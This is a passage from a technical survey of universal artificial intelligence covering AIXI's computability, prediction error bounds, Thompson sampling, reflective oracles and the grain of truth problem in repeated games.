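summed over the possible next percepts e. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, this is at most ln 2 times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from μ to ξ for that step, in bits. The expected divergences of the individual steps add up to the divergence between the two distributions over whole histories. By the log-loss bound for Bayes mixtures, that divergence is at most log₂(1/w(μ)), or K(μ) bits. The expected total squared error over all time is therefore at most

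K(μ) · ln 2.

For K = 20 this is about 13.9. With two possible percepts, a forecast that is off by 0.1 has a squared error of 0.02, so the agent can expect to make at most 693 forecasts that bad, however long it runs.

The mixture can still make errors late in a sequence. Leike points out that the probability it assigns to the next symbol of a computable sequence approaches 1 more slowly than any computable function. Suppose every symbol so far has been a 1. The hypothesis that the first 0 will come at step one billion has a short program, because one billion has a short description. Its weight is therefore far above one in a billion, and it keeps that weight until the step has passed.

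K also depends on the universal machine. If a c-bit program can translate programs for one machine into programs for another, switching from the first machine to the second raises K by at most c. A 1,000-bit translator can therefore raise the error bound by as much as 693. For a forecaster this increase is fixed, and Solomonoff's method eventually succeeds with any universal machine. But c can be arbitrarily large, so no finite-time guarantee holds for all machines.

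Leike also describes a computable alternative, the *speed prior*, which favours programs that are fast as well as short. It covers only distributions that a program can estimate in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the data's length. Its guarantee is also weaker, because in a deterministic environment the bound on the number of mistakes grows with the logarithm of the number of predictions, while the bound for Solomonoff's prior is constant.

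### AIXI

AIXI is the policy that is optimal for the universal mixture. Its models are the lower semicomputable environments, which take the agent's actions as input and produce percepts that never depend on future actions. To choose an action, AIXI evaluates

max over aₜ, Σ over eₜ, max over aₜ₊₁, Σ over eₜ₊₁, …

of the discounted rewards times the probability that ξ gives to the percepts. For each possible action, it averages over the percepts that might follow. For each of those percepts, it assumes that it will take the best next action, and so on into the future. The agent needs no separate rule for learning, because conditioning ξ on the history already reweights the environments by Bayes' rule. With two actions, two percepts and an effective horizon of 459 steps, this calculation has about 10²⁷⁶ branches, and every branch needs a value of ξ that no program can compute exactly.

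AIXI's guarantees still assume that the environment is computable. For prediction, a slight violation of this assumption may do little harm. Leike considers a coin whose bias is an incomputable number. Solomonoff's prior gives probability 0 to the event that the share of heads tends to this number, so the probabilities it assigns to the infinite future never become correct. But computable biases can approximate the true one as closely as we like, and the prior's forecasts of the next few tosses are wrong only on a fraction of steps that tends to zero.

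The second assumption is that the environment is separate from the agent. AIXI mathematically requires this, as Leike and Hutter's proof that AIXI is incomputable shows. If a program could compute AIXI's actions, we could build a computable environment that simulates AIXI. This environment would give a reward of 0 as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and 1 at every step once the agent has done anything else.

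This environment has some prior weight w. AIXI never deviates from its own policy, so it always receives 0. Because it learns to predict the results of its policy, its estimate of that policy's value eventually falls below w. But the environment has correctly predicted everything AIXI has seen, so its posterior weight is at least w. A single deviation is worth 1 in this environment, so deviating has a value of at least w under the mixture. AIXI takes the action with the highest value under the mixture, so it would deviate from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

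The argument holds for every universal machine. It also implies that AIXI's class contains no environment in which a second AIXI acts. Leike later removes this limitation with reflective oracles, which answer questions about programs that may themselves query the oracle.

### How close a program can come

Leike and Hutter then ask whether a program can at least approximate AIXI. With Hutter's original definition and an infinite horizon, no program can do this for some universal machines, even if we accept actions slightly worse than the best.

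One is that two actions may be exactly equally good. The estimates of their values then converge to the same number, and which estimate is higher may keep changing forever, so the choice never settles. An agent that only has to come within ε of the optimal value can take either action without finding out whether they are tied.

The other is the infinite horizon. The original formula takes the total reward up to step m, weights it by the probability that the environment is still producing percepts at step m, and lets m go to infinity. Rewards therefore count only in histories that continue forever. Leike and Hutter's replacement formula counts each reward when it arrives, weighted by the probability of reaching that step. Because rewards are never negative, looking further ahead never lowers the total, which makes the value limit-computable.

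With this formula, a policy whose value is within ε of AIXI's is limit-computable for every universal machine, and ε may shrink over time at any computable rate. The exact policy is still incomputable, and Leike and Hutter's bounds leave open whether it is limit-computable. If the agent already knows its environment, and that environment is computable and never ends, a program can compute a policy within ε of the best, and an exactly optimal policy is limit-computable. AIXI's problem is harder because it must learn which environment is the true one.

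A limit-computable agent is far from practical. A program that approximates it can propose an action at any time, but nobody can tell whether it has run long enough for the action to be good. Hutter also defined a computable agent, AIXI*tl*, which searches for the policy it can prove best among programs of limited length and running time. Leike notes that it does not converge to AIXI as these limits grow. He recommends treating AIXI as an abstract description of a powerful learner rather than a design. He also notes that neural networks easily outperform existing approximations of AIXI.

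### Death or ignorance

The change of formula also changes what the agent does. In an example from Leike and Hutter, one action gives a reward of 1, and then the environment ends. The other gives a small reward, say 0.01, and then the environment continues forever without further reward. Under the original formula, the reward of 1 has no value because no history that includes it continues forever, so AIXI chooses the reward of 0.01. Under the new formula, it chooses the reward of 1.

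The new formula in effect treats missing probability as death, with a reward of 0 from then on. When all rewards lie between 0 and 1, death is the worst possible outcome. If we subtract 1 from every reward, death still counts as 0, which is now the best possible outcome. With semimeasures, this shift can therefore change which policy is best, which it never does with ordinary probabilities.

For example, a safe action has a value of 0.5. A risky action has a value of 0.9 with probability 0.5, and the other 0.5 of the probability is missing. The risky action is worth 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, so the agent chooses the safe one. If we subtract 1 from every reward, the safe action is worth −0.5 and the risky one is worth 0.5 × (−0.1) = −0.05, so the agent chooses the risky one.

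As Suwandi reports, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) distinguish two interpretations of the missing probability and develop a value function for each. If it means that the history has ended, the designer has to decide how good or bad that ending is. If it expresses ignorance, the history continues in some way that the model leaves unspecified. In the example, an ignorant agent could conclude only that the risky action is worth between 0.45 and 0.95. Subtracting 1 from every reward lowers both this range and the value of the safe action by 1, so an agent that always judges by the bottom of the range would choose the safe action before and after the change. The choice of interpretation therefore affects behaviour, and the mathematics of the universal prior does not determine which interpretation to use.

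### When a bad prior lasts forever

A forecaster recovers from a badly chosen universal machine after a limited number of errors, but an agent may never recover, because its prior also determines, through its actions, which evidence it collects.

Suppose an agent can either wait, which always pays 0.1, or work, which always pays 1. Its prior gives a weight of 0.95 to an environment that also pays 0.1 for waiting but pays 0 forever once the agent has worked. The remaining 0.05 covers every other computable environment. Working is worth at most 0.05 under this prior, and waiting is worth at least 0.095, so the agent waits. Waiting pays 0.1 in both the true and the false environment, so nothing the agent then observes counts against the false one. Making the agent more patient would not help, because in the false environment the rewards never recover after it works.

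Every computable environment has a positive weight here, so the agent has a grain of truth. Leike calls this kind of prior *dogmatic*, and shows that it can still lock a Bayesian agent into a bad policy as long as the policy earns some reward. A natural universal machine may not give such a strange environment so much weight, but the theory offers no test for which machines are natural. It only guarantees that the weights assigned by any two universal machines differ by at most a constant factor.

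Leike also shows that the known optimality results for AIXI are either subjective or trivial. Shane Legg and Hutter had proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its average value over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. AIXI scores highest if it uses the same prior as the measure, but with another prior the ranking can be completely different.

A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike proves that in the class of all computable environments every policy is Pareto optimal, even one that always presses the same button. Suppose two deterministic policies first choose different actions after some history. Some computable environment leads to that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever to an agent that takes the first policy's action and 0 forever to an agent that takes any other.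 The second policy does worse than the first in that environment, so it does not do at least as well in every environment.

Hutter had also proved that if some policy converges to the optimal value in every environment of a class, then the Bayesian agent for that class does too. Kim and Lee call this property *self-optimizing*, and define it for histories that another policy may have generated. The result is useful for smaller classes, but Leike notes that the condition fails for the full class, since Orseau proved that AIXI can stop exploring too early there.

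### Thompson sampling

*Thompson sampling* avoids permanent dogmatism by using the same beliefs differently. The agent draws one environment at random from its posterior, follows the optimal policy for that environment for about one effective horizon, then updates the posterior and draws again. If an environment has a posterior weight of 0.3, the agent therefore follows the optimal policy for it about 30% of the time.

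This would eventually lead the agent with two levers to try the right one, which it never did despite believing with probability 0.3 that it always pays 1. Pulling the left lever does not change the agent's beliefs, so each new draw gives it a 30% chance of trying the right one. After ten draws, the probability that it has tried the right lever is 97%.

Leike proves that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal over any countable class of environments that contains the true one, including the class of all computable environments. The expected gap between its value and the optimal value goes to zero. The result does not depend on the choice of universal machine, because any positive prior weight on the true environment is enough. But it gives no rate of convergence, and the agent may take a very long time to draw an environment with a prior weight of one in a million.

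Exploring also leads the agent into traps. Suppose that working really does ruin the agent, and that its prior assigns probability 0.95 to this environment and 0.05 to one in which working gives a reward of 1. Waiting never changes these odds, so each draw has a 5% chance of making the agent work, and after 50 draws it has ruined itself with probability 92%. This outcome is compatible with asymptotic optimality, even though the Bayesian agent would have waited and received a reward of 0.1 per step forever.

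To obtain sublinear regret, Leike has to assume that the environment is recoverable and that the discounting meets mild conditions. He concedes that the real world is full of fatal mistakes. A robot that drives off a cliff cannot learn from the experience, and people avoid many such errors through reflexes and upbringing.

Other agents add deliberate exploration to AIXI. One of them, BayesExp, is weakly asymptotically optimal, meaning that the running average of its gap to the optimal value goes to zero. However, it relies on optimal policies that are generally not limit-computable. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) presents a limit-computable variant that is also weakly asymptotically optimal and is therefore easier to approximate.

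Leike draws from these results the practical lesson that an agent should explore for a whole effective horizon at a time. Many practical agents instead take an occasional random action. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to pass several obstacles before earning any points, and DQN, an early game-playing algorithm that explored this way, never scored.

### Predicting returns instead of environments

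Kim and Lee's model-free agent, AIQI, predicts the total discounted reward over the next H steps for each action. It takes the action with the highest average prediction, except that with a small probability τ it explores by acting at random. Even with this exploration, it comes within any chosen ε of the optimal value in the long run.

The agent can only check such a prediction H steps later. Kim and Lee therefore rotate between at least H predictors, so that each receives the outcome of its last prediction before making another. As the predictions improve, the agent switches to higher-value actions, which improves the policy whose returns it is predicting. The proof tracks how an error at one step affects the value of later steps.

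For ε = 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the proof requires the agent to act at random at most once in 10,000 steps and to predict returns over 917 steps to the nearest 1/10,000. The proof also has to cover every course of action over the next few hundred steps, even though the agent tries almost none of them. With two actions, the predictors' error must therefore fall below 10⁻¹⁶⁰⁰ before the guarantee takes effect. The theorem shows that explicit environment models are unnecessary in principle, but not that AIQI would learn in a reasonable time.

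AIQI's grain-of-truth condition is also harder to meet than AIXI's, because its predictors must correctly predict the returns of a policy that depends on those predictors. Kim and Lee use a reflective oracle to construct a class that satisfies this condition.

AIQI is also worse than AIXI at learning from another agent's experience. Suppose its data come from an agent that always walked away after opening a certain door, even though there was a reward behind it. AIQI would learn that opening the door leads to no reward, because it predicts returns under the policy that produced the data. An agent with an environment model could work out that it should open the door and walk through to the reward. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI can fail in this way even in environment classes where a self-optimizing policy exists.

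They also apply their method to Self-AIXI, an agent that Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023. It learns a model of its environment and a model of its own behaviour, and uses both to estimate the value of each action without planning ahead. The original proof that it is asymptotically optimal relied on assumptions that Kim and Lee consider unjustified. They can prove a slightly weaker result without those assumptions if Self-AIXI occasionally acts at random.

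### When the predictor is only approximate

Any agent that people can build must approximate the universal mixture. Suwandi studies how much of the error bound still holds under such an approximation. The approximate model trains on episodes in which a fixed training policy acts in environments sampled from the prior. Its training error η is its average extra log loss per episode, in bits, compared with the exact mixture.

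A model can have a small average error but a large error in a rare environment. An environment with prior weight 2⁻²⁰ appears in about one training episode in a million. A model that has more than 1,000 bits of excess loss in every such episode, and none in any other, has an average error of only 0.001 bits.

The agent's own choices can add to the problem. Let κ be the largest ratio between how often the deployed agent reaches a history and takes a certain action there, and how often the training policy did. Full coverage, κ = 1, means that the deployed agent does nothing more often than in training. Suwandi's bound on the total squared prediction error in an environment of weight w is

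2 ln 2 · (log₂(1/w) + κη/w).

With w = 2⁻²⁰, η = 0.001 and κ = 1, this is about 1,480, compared with about 14 for the exact mixture. A tighter version of the bound gives about 940. Reducing that to 21 would require a training error of a millionth of a bit. If the agent often takes an action that was a hundred times rarer in training, so that κ = 100, the simpler bound rises to about 145,000. The total error over H steps can never exceed 2H, so these bounds are uninformative for short episodes.

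The large penalty can actually occur and is not just a weakness of the proof. Suwandi shows that one universal mixture contains infinitely many computable environments where the extra error reaches the order of κη · 2^K. Each environment first produces a long string with no short description and then only zeros. The approximate model agrees with the mixture until the string is complete, then predicts each symbol with a coin toss for a long time. This adds little error in training, because the string almost never appears, but the errors accumulate in the environment that produces it. A computable model can fail in the same way, although it may need a different table of predictions for each environment and length of episode.

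This penalty for a rare environment depends on how much evidence for the environment the agent has seen before it makes a prediction. If all environments look the same until the last step, the agent makes its predictions in a situation that was common in training, and the penalty is at most the factor κ, however small w is.

Planning with the model adds a further risk, because the agent looks for the actions with the highest predicted reward. In one of Suwandi's examples, the agent makes 20 choices between 0 and 1. Every sequence of choices gives an average reward of 0.5 except 20 zeros in a row, which gives 0.25 but for which the model predicts 0.75. Random training produces this sequence about once in a million episodes, so the training error is less than a millionth of a bit. The planner nevertheless picks this sequence and gets half the reward that any other sequence would have given.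 Conversely, if training never includes a better action, a model with zero training error may underestimate its reward, and the agent then never learns that the action is better.

For rewards between 0 and 1, Suwandi bounds the error in a policy's value by the probability that the policy reaches a poorly covered situation, plus a term proportional to the square root of the training error. This bound is useful even when κ is infinite, which happens whenever the agent can do something that never happened in training. But it applies only to a policy's average value under the prior, so a policy can look nearly optimal and still fail completely in the true environment.

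These results cover finite episodes and models whose probabilities sum to 1. Extending them to AIXI would require deciding what missing probability means. Suwandi also proves that if the mixture contains every computable deterministic sequence, no single computable predictor can keep its training error bounded as episodes grow without limit. It is still unknown whether limiting a model's size or running time would reduce the penalty for rare environments.

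## Environments that contain other learners: the grain of truth problem

AIXI's model class includes every computable environment but none that contains a second AIXI. The same problem arises whenever learners interact. Each learner is part of the other's environment, and a learner that considers a wide range of opponents is usually too complex to be one of the opponents it considers. Economists encountered this problem in repeated games before anyone studied it for AIXI.

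### Kalai and Lehrer's problem

In an infinitely repeated game, the players choose actions simultaneously in each round, see what everyone chose, and receive rewards that depend on that round's actions. Game theorists call a player's policy its *strategy*. A *best response* is a strategy that earns the highest expected discounted reward against the other players' strategies. In a *Nash equilibrium*, every player's strategy is a best response to the others. In an *ε-Nash equilibrium*, no player could gain more than ε by changing only its own strategy.

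In 1993, Kalai and Lehrer asked whether players who do not know one another's strategies would learn to play an equilibrium. In their model, each player knows its own rewards, has a prior over its opponents' strategies, updates it by Bayes' rule, and always plays a best response to its current beliefs. They proved that if the true course of play is absolutely continuous with respect to every player's beliefs, play eventually comes arbitrarily close to that of an ε-Nash equilibrium. The players need not know one another's rewards, and they never explore just for the sake of exploring.

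The condition on beliefs is hard to satisfy. Suppose every player's prior covers the same class of strategies. If the best response to such a prior lies outside the class, each player is using a strategy that its opponents have ruled out. The *grain of truth problem* is to find a broad class of strategies such that a player whose beliefs cover the class always has a best response within it.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) points out that a class of strategies can be too small or too large to be useful. A class that contains only the strategies of one Nash equilibrium satisfies the grain of truth condition, but its players have nothing to learn. The class of all strategies contains every best response, but it is uncountable, so no prior can give each strategy a positive weight.

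The class of all computable strategies is countable and contains everything an ordinary program could play. But no program can compute the mixture over this class, for the same reason that every computable forecaster fails on some computable sequence, and in general no program can compute a best response to the mixture. Two Bayesian players with this prior would each play an incomputable strategy while being certain that the other's strategy was computable.

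Limiting the programs' running time doesn't solve the problem, because the best response to a mixture of all programs within the limit generally takes longer to compute than the limit allows. In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) consider this typical of Bayesian agents, which usually need more computational power than the environments they model.

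### A small class that works

Kalai and Lehrer gave an example of a class that does contain its own best responses. In each round of the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players either cooperate or defect. Suppose both get 0.75 if they both cooperate and 0.25 if they both defect. If only one defects, it gets 1 and the other gets 0. A *grim trigger* strategy g(t) cooperates until round t or until the opponent defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. The class contains g(t) for every t, including g(∞), which cooperates for as long as the opponent does.

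After the first defection, every strategy in this class defects forever, and the best response to certain defection is to defect too. A player therefore only chooses when to defect first, and each choice amounts to a grim trigger strategy. So the best response is in the class, whatever the player's prior over the class.

Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and a player believes that its opponent will defect in the next round with probability q and otherwise cooperate for as long as the player does. Defecting now earns a total discounted reward of 3.25, from a reward of 1 now and 0.25 in every later round. Cooperating until the opponent defects earns 7.5 − 4.725q. The player therefore cooperates unless q is above about 0.9. Two such players either both cooperate forever or both defect forever from some round on, depending on their priors.

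As Leike and colleagues note, the class stops working if we add *tit for tat*, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last action. Suppose a player has just defected against an opponent that it believes is playing tit for tat. The opponent will retaliate once. The player does best to cooperate during the retaliation and afterwards, which restores cooperation after a single round with a reward of 0. No strategy in the enlarged class does this, because grim trigger strategies never return to cooperation and tit for tat would answer the retaliation with another defection.

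### Matching pennies

In *matching pennies*, two players each show one side of a coin. The first player gets 1 if the sides match, the second gets 1 if they differ, and the loser gets 0. Each player wants to predict the other without being predictable.

Suppose both players are programs with copies of each other's code. If each tries to predict which side the other will show by running the other's program, the first program runs the second, which runs the first again, and neither ever finishes. Wyeth and colleagues compare this to a scene in *The Princess Bride* in which Vizzini tries to work out which cup holds the poison from what his opponent expects him to think.

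The only equilibrium of a single round is for both players to toss fair coins. But a player that maximizes expected reward never strictly prefers to toss a coin. If the first player thinks its opponent will show heads with probability exactly 0.5, then heads, tails and a coin toss are equally good. If it thinks the probability is 0.51, it shows heads for certain. An opponent who knew this forecast would then show tails, which would make the forecast wrong.

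### What Nachbar ruled out

Nachbar (2005), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, extends a theorem he published in 1997, which suggested that this conflict was unavoidable. For a large class of repeated games, he shows that no beliefs can allow players to learn, cover a sufficiently diverse set of strategies, and include best responses among the strategies they anticipate. Leike and colleagues' successors, Wyeth and colleagues, restate the result as four conditions that no class of strategies can satisfy together:

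- *Learnability*: each player learns to predict the other's actions.
- *Caution and symmetry*: simple changes to a strategy in the class, such as swapping the names of the actions, give another strategy in the class.
- *Purity*: for some fixed ε above zero, every randomizing strategy in the class has a deterministic counterpart in the class. At every step, the randomizing strategy gives the counterpart's action a probability above ε.
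- *Consistency*: each player always has an ε-best response in the class.

The theorem applies to games in which no action is a best response to every opponent action, and in which a player does better by replying to the opponent's action than by revealing its own first. In matching pennies, for example, a player gets 0 if it shows its coin first and 1 if it replies.

Matching pennies also shows why the conditions conflict. Every deterministic strategy σ for the first player has an "evil twin", a strategy for the second player that computes which side σ will show and shows the opposite. By caution and symmetry, the twin is in the class. If the first player uses σ against the twin, the first player gets 0 in every round. By learnability, the first player eventually predicts the twin almost perfectly, and could then earn nearly 1 per round by switching sides. So σ is not a best response to the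 first player's own beliefs. This holds for every deterministic σ in the class, so none of them can satisfy consistency.

A player that tosses a fair coin has no twin that always beats it. The purity condition removes this exception by guaranteeing a deterministic strategy that only makes moves the randomizing player might also make. The twin can then play against that strategy instead.

Norman (2022) objects that Nachbar asks for more learning than an equilibrium needs, because players need only be able to learn to predict optimal play, not every strategy their opponents could have chosen. If learnability is suitably weakened, beliefs can be consistent in many of the games that Nachbar's theorem covers, including coordination games, in which players gain by choosing compatible actions. This weaker requirement helps when players have a common interest, but it does not provide one broad class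 that works for every game.

### What Foster and Young ruled out

*On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) puts the uncertainty in the rewards instead. The players know the general form of the game but not their opponents' exact rewards, which differ from the standard ones by small random amounts drawn from a continuous distribution. The players are perfectly rational, meaning they always play an exact best response to their forecasts. They can learn about their opponents only from the actions they observe.

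Suppose the first player in matching pennies gets 1.003 for matching on heads and 1 for matching on tails, where the extra 0.003 was drawn at random. If the player cares only about the next round, it is indifferent between heads and tails only when it gives the opponent's heads a probability of 1/2.003, or about 0.49925. At any other forecast, it shows one side with certainty. If its forecasts don't depend on the random amount, they can take only countably many values, one for each finite history, while the random amount can be any real number in an interval. The probability that a forecast ever makes the player indifferent is therefore zero.

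So with probability one, the players never randomize. If they learned to predict each other, each would know which side the other was about to show, and the one about to lose would switch. As Foster and Young describe it, one player's prediction changes the other's behaviour, which makes the prediction wrong. For a positive fraction of the time, a forecast differs substantially from the true probability of the action. Foster and Young prove that this happens in some games whatever learning rule the players use.

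### Reflective oracles

In 2015, Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced the *reflective oracle*, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including programs that query the same oracle. A query consists of a program, its input and a probability p. It asks whether the program outputs 1 with probability above p. The programs may toss coins, and in the simplest version they output either 0 or 1. Leike and colleagues define the oracle by two rules:

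- If the program outputs 1 with probability above p, the oracle answers 1.
- If the program outputs 0 with probability above 1 − p, the oracle answers 0.

In all other cases, the oracle may give either answer or choose between them at random. For a program that always finishes, these cases arise only if it outputs 1 with probability exactly p.

The oracle's freedom to randomize prevents a contradiction. A program could ask the oracle whether the program itself outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, and then output the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always answered 1, the program would always output 0, and the second rule would require the answer 0. If the oracle always answered 0, the program would always output 1, and the first rule would require the answer 1.

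If the oracle answers 1 with probability q, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If q is below 1/2, the program outputs 1 more than half the time, so the oracle must always answer 1, which contradicts q being below 1/2. If q is above 1/2, the program outputs 0 more than half the time, so the oracle must always answer 0, which is also a contradiction. Every reflective oracle must therefore answer this query with q = 1/2. The rules allow this because the program then outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and in that case the oracle may randomize.

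A program can also use the oracle to measure the probability that another program outputs 1. It first queries the oracle with p = 1/2, then with 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and so on. Each query halves the remaining interval, so ten queries determine the probability to within 1/1,024. The program never has to simulate the other program, so two players can predict each other without an infinite regress.

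The oracle also handles programs that can run forever without output. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise never finishes. The oracle may treat it as a program that outputs 1 with some fixed probability from 0.3 to 0.5 and outputs 0 the rest of the time. This divides the missing 0.2 between the two outputs, which removes the missing probability that complicates the universal prior. The completed programs define ordinary probability distributions, and a program can list them.

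The original proof that reflective oracles exist gives no way to construct one. Leike and colleagues prove that at least one of them is limit-computable. Their program lists all possible queries. At stage k, it assigns each of the first k queries a provisional answer, which is a probability that is a multiple of 2⁻ᵏ. For k = 3, each of the three queries has nine possible values, which gives 729 combinations. The program tests a combination by running the queried programs for k steps, and if the answers break the rules, it goes back and tries another. It returns to each stage only finitely many times, so the answers converge.

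### A class that contains its own best responses

To solve the grain of truth problem, we fix one reflective oracle and take the class of all strategies that a probabilistic program can compute with access to that oracle. The class includes every computable strategy, because a program need not use the oracle. We must still show that the class contains the mixture of its own members and a best response to that mixture.

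The mixture is hard to compute because it predicts an opponent's next action by dividing the probability of the longer history by the probability of the history so far, and a program may be able to estimate these probabilities only from below. Wyeth and colleagues therefore construct a program that obtains the denominator by querying the oracle about its own earlier forecasts. The oracle fills in any missing probability. The resulting strategy is in the class and assigns every history at least as much probability as a mixture of the whole class does.

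For the best response, a program with the oracle can compute the value of each action to any accuracy, but it might never find out whether two actions are exactly tied. Leike and colleagues avoid this by constructing a second program that outputs 1 with probability

(value of heads − value of tails + 1)/2.

If heads has value 0.6 and tails 0.5, this probability is 0.55. The player asks the oracle whether the probability exceeds 1/2 and shows heads if the answer is 1. If the values are tied, the probability is exactly 1/2 and the oracle may answer at random. This does no harm because both actions are equally good, and it is how the player randomizes in matching pennies.

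Wyeth and colleagues distinguish a weak and a strong form of the *grain of truth property*. Both require the class to contain a best response to each player's beliefs. Each player's true environment consists of the game and the other players' strategies. The weak form also requires this environment to be absolutely continuous with respect to that player's beliefs. The strong form requires it to be one of the player's models, with positive prior weight.

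The weak form is enough for Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. Suppose all players know a computable repeated game, use the mixture as their belief about each opponent, and play best responses within the class. Wyeth and colleagues show that for every ε, with probability one, play eventually stays close to that of some ε-Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care almost only about the next round eventually choose heads and tails with nearly equal probability.

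This does not contradict Nachbar's theorem, because the class violates the purity condition. Given a list of all the programs, one strategy in the class uses the oracle in round t to find which action program t is more likely to take, then does the opposite. Any deterministic program in the class appears on the list. If it is program 50, for example, the strategy is certain to take a different action from it in round 50. So no deterministic strategy in the class always chooses an action that this strategy might also take.

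Foster and Young's argument fails for the new class for a different reason. It needs rewards that can vary by arbitrary real amounts, and a countable class can't include all of these variations. The oracle also determines how to fill in the probabilities of programs that don't finish, which can shift the players' forecasts enough to make the values of two actions exactly equal. The players can then randomize and still be perfectly rational. This reply depends on excluding arbitrary real variations in the rewards, so it doesn't refute Foster and Young's theorem in their own setting.

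Leike and colleagues claimed in 2016 that Kalai and Lehrer's result followed immediately from their construction. Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the 2016 paper, say that it did not fully formulate or prove this solution correctly. The 2016 paper concentrated on environments and Thompson sampling, and did not explicitly construct the class of strategies that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem requires. It also said that all players must know the others are Bayesian, which is unnecessary. Wyeth and colleagues supply the missing construction and proof, and extend reflective oracles from two possible outputs to any finite number.

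### When the game is also unknown

A Bayesian player that must learn the game as well as its opponents' strategies may fail to reach equilibrium, even if its prior has a grain of truth. Leike and colleagues give an example in matching pennies, where the first player repeats heads, heads, tails forever and the second always shows heads. The first wins two thirds of the rounds and the second wins the rest, but each could win every round by responding to the other's obvious pattern.

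Yet under some dogmatic priors, like the one that kept an agent from working, both players keep to these strategies forever. Each earns some reward from its current strategy and believes that any deviation would very likely end its rewards for good.

Thompson sampling avoids this by sometimes acting on less likely hypotheses. Leike and colleagues show that if every player uses Thompson sampling over the environments that programs with the oracle can produce, the probability that a player's strategy is an ε-best response tends to 1 for every ε > 0. The game need not repeat, and the players need not know at first that other players exist. Because a reflective oracle can be limit-computable, these strategies can be too.

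Wyeth and colleagues state the condition behind this result as a version of the strong grain of truth property that replaces the best response with the Thompson sampling strategy. They also require prior weights that sum to exactly 1 and that a program with access to the oracle can estimate. The weights of the usual universal prior sum to less than 1, so the player would sometimes fail to draw an environment.

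The resulting equilibrium is weaker than the one available to players who know the game and one another's strategies. Leike and colleagues prove that such players have optimal strategies that are best responses even after histories that never occur. Thompson samplers generally learn to respond well only to histories they encounter.

### Agents that predict their own actions

In all these results, a player has beliefs about its opponents but treats its own action as a free choice. An agent could instead treat its own actions as part of the world and predict them the same way it predicts its observations.

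*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies the most direct way to do this. Its *joint AIXI* applies Solomonoff's prior to the whole sequence of actions and percepts. Unlike ordinary AIXI, it treats its own actions as evidence, giving more weight to hypotheses that predicted them.

This can prevent joint AIXI from learning even a trivial environment. Suppose the agent's only percept is a reward equal to its last action, 0 or 1. Ordinary AIXI quickly learns the rule. But Wyeth and Hutter show that for some incomputable sequence of actions, the probability joint AIXI gives to the correct next reward does not converge to 1. The probability it gives to the correct sequence of rewards tends to zero.

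The failure comes from the missing probability in Solomonoff's prior. If we rescale each forecast so that the probabilities of the possible next symbols sum to 1, joint AIXI learns to predict every deterministic computable environment, whatever actions it takes. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether this extends to environments with chance events. They also leave open whether joint AIXI would ever choose the harmful actions itself, because an adversary can choose them in their proof.

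A reflective version of AIXI does not need to assume adversarial actions, because its own policy is in the class it learns about. Wyeth and Hutter consider this an excellent approach to agents that are part of their environment. They say its serious limitation is that it still assumes unlimited computation, which makes it unclear how such an agent would treat opportunities to improve itself.

Reflective oracles also fill a gap in the original convergence proof for Self-AIXI. The proof assumed that the agent's policy was in the class over which the agent held beliefs, but did not construct such a class. Wyeth and colleagues construct one. They do not address another condition in the proof, about how the agent behaves after actions it would not normally take.

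*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends self-prediction to games. Its agents have beliefs about whole *universes*, each of which describes both the agent and everything around it. An agent's own action can then be evidence about what a similar agent will do.

Suppose two copies of an agent play one round of the prisoner's dilemma. In the standard analysis, each should defect, because defecting adds 0.25 to its reward whatever the other does. Now suppose one copy believes that the other will make the same choice with probability c. If it treats its own choice as evidence of the other's, its expected reward is 0.75c for cooperating and 0.25c + (1 − c) for defecting. Cooperating is better when c is above 2/3.

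This is *evidential decision theory*, in which an agent treats its own choice as evidence about the world and picks the action with the best expected outcome given that evidence. *Causal decision theory* considers only the effects of an action, and its defenders object that an agent's choice does not cause its copy to cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues reply that an agent inside the world should use its similarity to other agents when it predicts them.

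A universal prior also favours such similarities. If an agent takes 1,000 bits to describe, two unrelated agents of this size take about 2,000 bits, while two copies take little more than 1,000. Meulemans and colleagues use a reflective oracle to construct a prior that covers all computable universes and has a grain of truth. They prove that their agents converge to an approximate *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's policy is nearly a best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices correlate with those of others. This differs from a Nash equilibrium and can include cooperation between copies in the one-round game.

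### Is the problem solved?

Wyeth and colleagues describe their result as a formal and general solution to the grain of truth problem. Their class of strategies contains all computable strategies and the best responses for every reasonable prior over the class, and it leads Bayesian players to equilibrium. They add that the class can be limit-computable, so ordinary programs can approximate it arbitrarily closely.

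In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) describe the same work as recent progress but call the problem open. They want a "general and natural" class that contains its own learner, and they judge a learner by its regret. The two sides therefore disagree partly about what a solution must achieve.

Convergence to equilibrium does not imply low regret. Suppose a Thompson sampler defects once against an opponent that plays g(∞). The opponent then defects forever, and the sampler's best response is to do the same. This outcome satisfies the conclusion of the convergence theorem, although the sampler gets 0.25 per round and could have had 0.75 by always cooperating.

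If regret compares the learner with the best strategy against its actual opponent, no learner can have low regret against all computable strategies. One possible opponent cooperates forever if the learner cooperates in the first round, and otherwise defects from the second round on. Another does the reverse. After the right first move, the learner can earn 1 per round by defecting, but after the wrong one it can earn at most 0.25 per round. However the learner chooses its first move, even at random, its expected regret against at least one of these opponents grows by at least 0.375 per round. So a class that contains a low-regret learner must leave out some computable strategies, unless regret is defined by a weaker standard.

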